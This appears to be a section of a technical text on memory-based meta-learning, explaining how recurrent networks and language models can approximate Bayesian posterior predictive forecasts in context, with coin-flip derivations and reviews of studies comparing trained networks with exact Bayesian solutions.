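In the methods described so far, learning from new data means changing the weights or the distribution over them. A recurrent network can also learn with its weights fixed, because its hidden state changes with every symbol it reads. Suppose the training set contains many sequences, each from a different source, such as coins with different biases. A network trained on them with ordinary log loss learns to infer which kind of source produced the sequence it is reading. Researchers call this memory-based meta-learning, or in-context learning when the network is a language model and the sequence is its prompt. One weight setting is enough for this inference, but the inference doesn't account for uncertainty about the weights.

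### Why log loss leads to a posterior predictive

Let $p(\theta)$ be the share of sequences that come from source $\theta$, and $p(x\mid\theta)$ the probability that this source produces the sequence $x$. A predictor that gives $x$ the probability $q(x)$ has the expected log loss

$$\sum_\theta p(\theta)\sum_x p(x\mid\theta)\,[-\log q(x)] = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) = H[p]+\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $p(x)=\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(x\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the sequence averaged over sources. The first step works because the loss depends on the sequence alone, so the sum over sources can be done first. No predictor can change the entropy $H[p]$, and the KL divergence is zero only when $q=p$. The best predictor therefore gives every sequence its averaged probability. Dividing the probability of the first $t+1$ symbols by that of the first $t$ gives its next-symbol forecast:

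$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_{1:t})=\sum_\theta p(\theta\mid x_{1:t})\,p(x_{t+1}\mid\theta,x_{1:t}).$$

This is a posterior predictive distribution that averages over possible sources instead of weights. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule or label the sequences with their sources.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what a recurrent network needs for its hidden state to do the Bayesian updating. The weights stay fixed after training, so the hidden state has to hold everything about the past that affects the forecast. Every training sequence must start from the same hidden state. Some weight setting must also produce the right forecasts, and training has to find it.

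### Seven heads in ten flips

Suppose each sequence consists of flips of one coin, and the coins' biases are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the probability that the next flip is heads is

$$\frac{\int_0^1\theta^{8}(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta}{\int_0^1\theta^{7}(1-\theta)^3\,d\theta}=\frac{8}{12}\approx 0.667.$$

The general rule for the probability of heads is (heads + 1)/(flips + 2). After seven heads in ten flips, the maximum-likelihood estimate is 7/10, and its expected loss is only 0.0026 nats higher than the rule's. After three heads in three flips, the rule gives heads a probability of 0.8, while the maximum-likelihood estimate gives it 1 and has an infinite loss if the coin lands tails, which happens one time in five.

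A recurrent network can follow the rule exactly with a state of two numbers, the counts of heads and tails. Each flip adds one to one of the counts, and the scores for the softmax are $\log(\text{heads}+1)$ and $\log(\text{tails}+1)$. Because the state updates after each flip, joint forecasts are also correct.

One can also recover the posterior over the source from a network that outputs only next-symbol forecasts. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) applies predictive Monte Carlo, introduced by Fortini and Petrone, to transformers. For the coin, one would generate a very long run of further flips from the network, feeding each flip back in, and record the final share of heads. Over many runs, the shares follow the posterior over the bias, which after 7 heads in 10 has a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.13.

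### Trained networks compared with exact answers

Ortega and colleagues trained a network of 20 LSTM cells on 100,000 sequences of ten coin flips. When they plotted its memory along the two directions in which it varied most, the points formed a lattice much like a diagram of the counts of heads and tails. This evidence is only a visual resemblance in one small network.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) ran a more careful comparison in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They trained LSTMs on ten prediction tasks, including coins, three-sided dice and Gaussian measurements with an unknown mean, and on four tasks in which an agent chooses between two slot machines. The exact Bayesian solution to each task can be computed. They trained ten networks per task on 20-step sequences, then measured the KL divergence from the exact forecast, summed over all steps, for the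 prediction tasks and compared rewards for the slot machines. The trained networks were virtually indistinguishable from the exact solutions on both measures.

They also tested whether the hidden states held the same information as the exact statistics by training small networks to translate each into the other. Translating an LSTM state into counts and forecasting from the counts reproduced the LSTM's output well. The reverse translation was less accurate, probably because the LSTM can have different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, which have the same counts, since the loss does not reward discarding the order.

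The hidden states are weaker evidence of Bayesian updating than the forecasts are. On the prediction tasks, a few main directions explained 88% to 97% of the variation in the trained networks' states, compared with 93% to 98% in networks with random weights. An untrained recurrent network already keeps a record of its inputs, and training mainly has to teach it to use that record.

Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, made the problem harder by swapping the coin at unannounced points in the sequence. An exact predictor has to average over all the points where a swap might have happened. They trained simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, versions of both with a memory stack, and transformers on sequences of 256 flips, with ten random starts each. On one pattern of swaps, every network from every start nearly matched the exact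 algorithm. On another, the runs varied more, but the best run of each design came close, with a slightly larger error for the simple recurrent network. On sequences of up to 4,096 flips, every design got worse, and the LSTMs, with and without a stack, performed best.

### When the source is another network

The data source can be a network with a particular weight setting. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, drew random weights for a small feedforward network, used it to label random inputs, and trained a transformer to predict held-out labels from the remaining labeled examples. After training on many such data sets, the transformer can read a new one and output an approximate posterior predictive distribution in a single pass. By the derivation above, this distribution approximates the average of the small network's predictions over its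 weight posterior, without any sampling from that posterior.

They tested it on data sets of 100 labelled points, using small networks with two layers of 5 or 64 units. To reach the same loss, Bayes by Backprop took about 1,000 times as long per data set as the transformer, and NUTS, a version of HMC that chooses its own trajectory length, took about 10,000 times as long. These times exclude training the transformer, which is worthwhile only for someone with many data sets. On real tables with 30 labelled rows, a transformer trained on random networks of varying architecture had a calibration error of 0.025, compared with 0.089 for a network fitted with Bayes by Backprop and 0.066 for XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method.

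The approach would be hard to extend to the posterior of the 650-unit LSTM. The transformer would have to train on many corpora the size of the Penn Treebank, each generated by a random LSTM, and then read all 929,000 words of the Treebank itself. Corpora generated under a standard Gaussian prior would look nothing like English.

### Language models

No one specified the distribution over sources that generated a large language model's training data, so there is no exact Bayesian answer to compare its forecasts with. They can still be tested, because if the order of the examples carries no information, a Bayesian forecast must equal its own expected value after one more example, whatever the prior. For example, with a uniform prior and 7 heads in 10 flips, the forecast for heads is 2/3. It will become 9/13 after another head or 8/13 after a tail, and $\frac23\times\frac{9}{13}+\frac13\times\frac{8}{13}=\frac23$.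 Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that language models violate this condition and that their uncertainty does not shrink with more data as a Bayesian learner's would. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

In *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) accept that the violations rule out exact Bayesian prediction but ask how much loss they cause. They gave Qwen2.5, a family of transformer language models, random sequences of coin flips or of four symbols, and compared its forecasts with those of several formulas. For the four-symbol sequences, the table gives the KL divergence in bits from the 7-billion-weight model's forecasts to each formula's. The forecasts are averages over different orderings of the same examples.

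| Examples | Bayes, half a count added per symbol | Bayes, one count added per symbol | Observed frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.116 | 0.128 | 0.88 |
| 16 | 0.050 | 0.054 | 0.13 |
| 64 | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.020 |
| 256 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.006 |

With few examples, the model is much closer to the Bayesian forecasts than to the plug-in forecast from observed frequencies. The plug-in gives zero probability to symbols that have not yet appeared, so its divergence would be infinite if Chlon and colleagues had not mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into every predictor. The divergence of 0.88 therefore depends on that 1%. The model cannot be distinguished from the add-one rule, which they class as a frequentist plug-in but which is also the Bayesian forecast under a uniform prior. With 256 examples all the formulas agree, so a good match there does little to show which one the model follows.

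The comparison also rescales the model's probabilities so that those of the four symbols sum to 1. After four examples the model gave those symbols only 86% of its probability on average. Without the rescaling, its loss would be at least 0.21 bits higher, which is more than the 0.116 in the table. In a linear-regression test with four examples, the 7-billion-weight model was closer to the Bayesian forecast than to least squares, which was 1.43 bits away, but it was still 0.77 bits from the Bayesian forecast.

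The order of the examples made little difference on multiple-choice exam questions, where averaging over 16 orders lowered the loss by 0.0023 nats. On questions with several pieces of evidence in arbitrary order, averaging gained 0.104 nats per token for Qwen2.5-7B but only 0.010 for Llama-3.1-8B. Large language models therefore seem to smooth their forecasts roughly as a Bayesian would on simple counting tasks, without following Bayes' rule exactly.

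### Two posteriors

The hidden state holds a posterior over the source of the current sequence, computed with a prior that training has stored in the weights. The posterior over weights represents the uncertainty that remains given the whole training set, including uncertainty about that prior. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) state that their evidence of Bayesian updating in small networks concerns the source and does not establish a posterior over the weights.

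Suppose the training set contained only a few coins and left two weight settings equally probable. Setting A corresponds to a uniform prior over a coin's bias $\theta$, and setting B to a prior with density proportional to $(1-\theta)^4$, which favors low biases. After 7 heads in 10 flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is 8/12 under A and 8/16 under B. The observed flips are 7.8 times as probable under A, so the settings now have probabilities 0.886 and 0.114, and the full Bayesian forecast is $0.886\times0.667+0.114\times0.5=0.648$. Each network's hidden state does its own update, but weighing A against B requires running both networks.

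A and B disagree most at the start of a sequence, when A gives heads a probability of 0.5 and B gives it 0.17. After 700 heads in 1,000 flips, they give 0.700 and 0.697, because the flips outweigh either prior. Uncertainty about the weights therefore matters most for short sequences. Training on more coins would also narrow the weight posterior and settle the choice between A and B. Longer training sequences would help much less, because a thousand coins provide only a thousand biases to learn from, however many times each is flipped.

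*In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) calculates the loss from this remaining uncertainty in a model where documents come from a mixture of $D$ topics. With a vocabulary of $K$ words and $N$ training documents of $T$ words each, the loss exceeds its floor by about $DK/(2NT)$. For 100 topics, a vocabulary of 1,000 words and 10 million training words, the excess is 0.005 nats per word. The formula has the same form as $d/(2N)$ for an ordinary model, with $DK$ as the number of unknowns and $NT$ as the number of observations.

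### Where the hidden state falls short

A network that learned the exact rule by training only on coins with biases between 0.4 and 0.6 would put the probability of heads just under 0.6 even after 900 heads in 1,000 flips. More flips would narrow its implied posterior without making it more accurate. Genewein and colleagues saw the same behaviour when they tested networks on a pattern of swaps that the networks had not trained on. The networks trained on one of the original patterns did about as badly as the exact algorithm with the same wrong prior. Averaging over the weight posterior helps in such cases only if the plausible weight settings extrapolate differently.

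The number of different sources in training also affects which rule a network learns. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to do linear regression from up to 16 examples, where each source is a hidden list of eight coefficients. With up to about 64 different lists in training, the transformer behaved like a Bayesian predictor whose prior contained only those lists, and it failed on new ones. Beyond a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 lists, more training brought it closer to ridge regression, the best predictor when the coefficients are drawn from a Gaussian. It then handled new lists well, but its loss on the training mix was slightly higher than that of the exact Bayesian predictor for that mix.

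Falling short of the optimum in the derivation therefore helped on new tasks, though it is less clear whether this advantage lasts. Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training time for a smaller transformer and found the threshold unchanged. But *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports that, for a given number of training tasks, long enough training moves a model from a general rule towards one tied to those tasks. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* likewise finds that the general solution comes first and is later replaced, and that it lasts longer when there are more topics.

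The state must also be able to hold the statistics the forecast needs. Genewein and colleagues prove that a model without memory cannot learn the averaged forecast in general, however large it is. When Mikulik and colleagues replaced the LSTM with feedforward networks that read only the last few steps, performance fell dramatically for short windows, and on some tasks longer windows didn't fully restore it. Forecasting coin flips requires storing only two counts, but remembering arbitrary pairs of items requires storing far more. Agarwal and colleagues showed networks 16 pairs of symbols, with each symbol chosen from 256, then asked for one symbol's partner. Storing the pairs takes up to 256 bits. The transformer was always right, Mamba (a newer kind of recurrent network) was right 97.8% of the time, and the LSTM was right 0.5% of the time, which is about chance.

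In another of their tasks, a hidden condition changes at random from step to step, following probabilities given at the start of each sequence. The entropy of the LSTM's forecasts was off by 0.411 bits on average, against 0.049 for the transformer and 0.024 for Mamba. Agarwal and colleagues infer that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about a fixed unknown but cannot track one that changes, which is too strong, since Genewein's LSTMs tracked coins that changed without warning. The failure may come from how Agarwal and colleagues trained their LSTM, which had nine layers and used the same optimiser settings as the other networks. Training can fail to find a weight setting that does the right updating even when the recurrent network has one, so it is worth comparing the network's forecasts with exact ones on simulated sources before relying on its hidden state.
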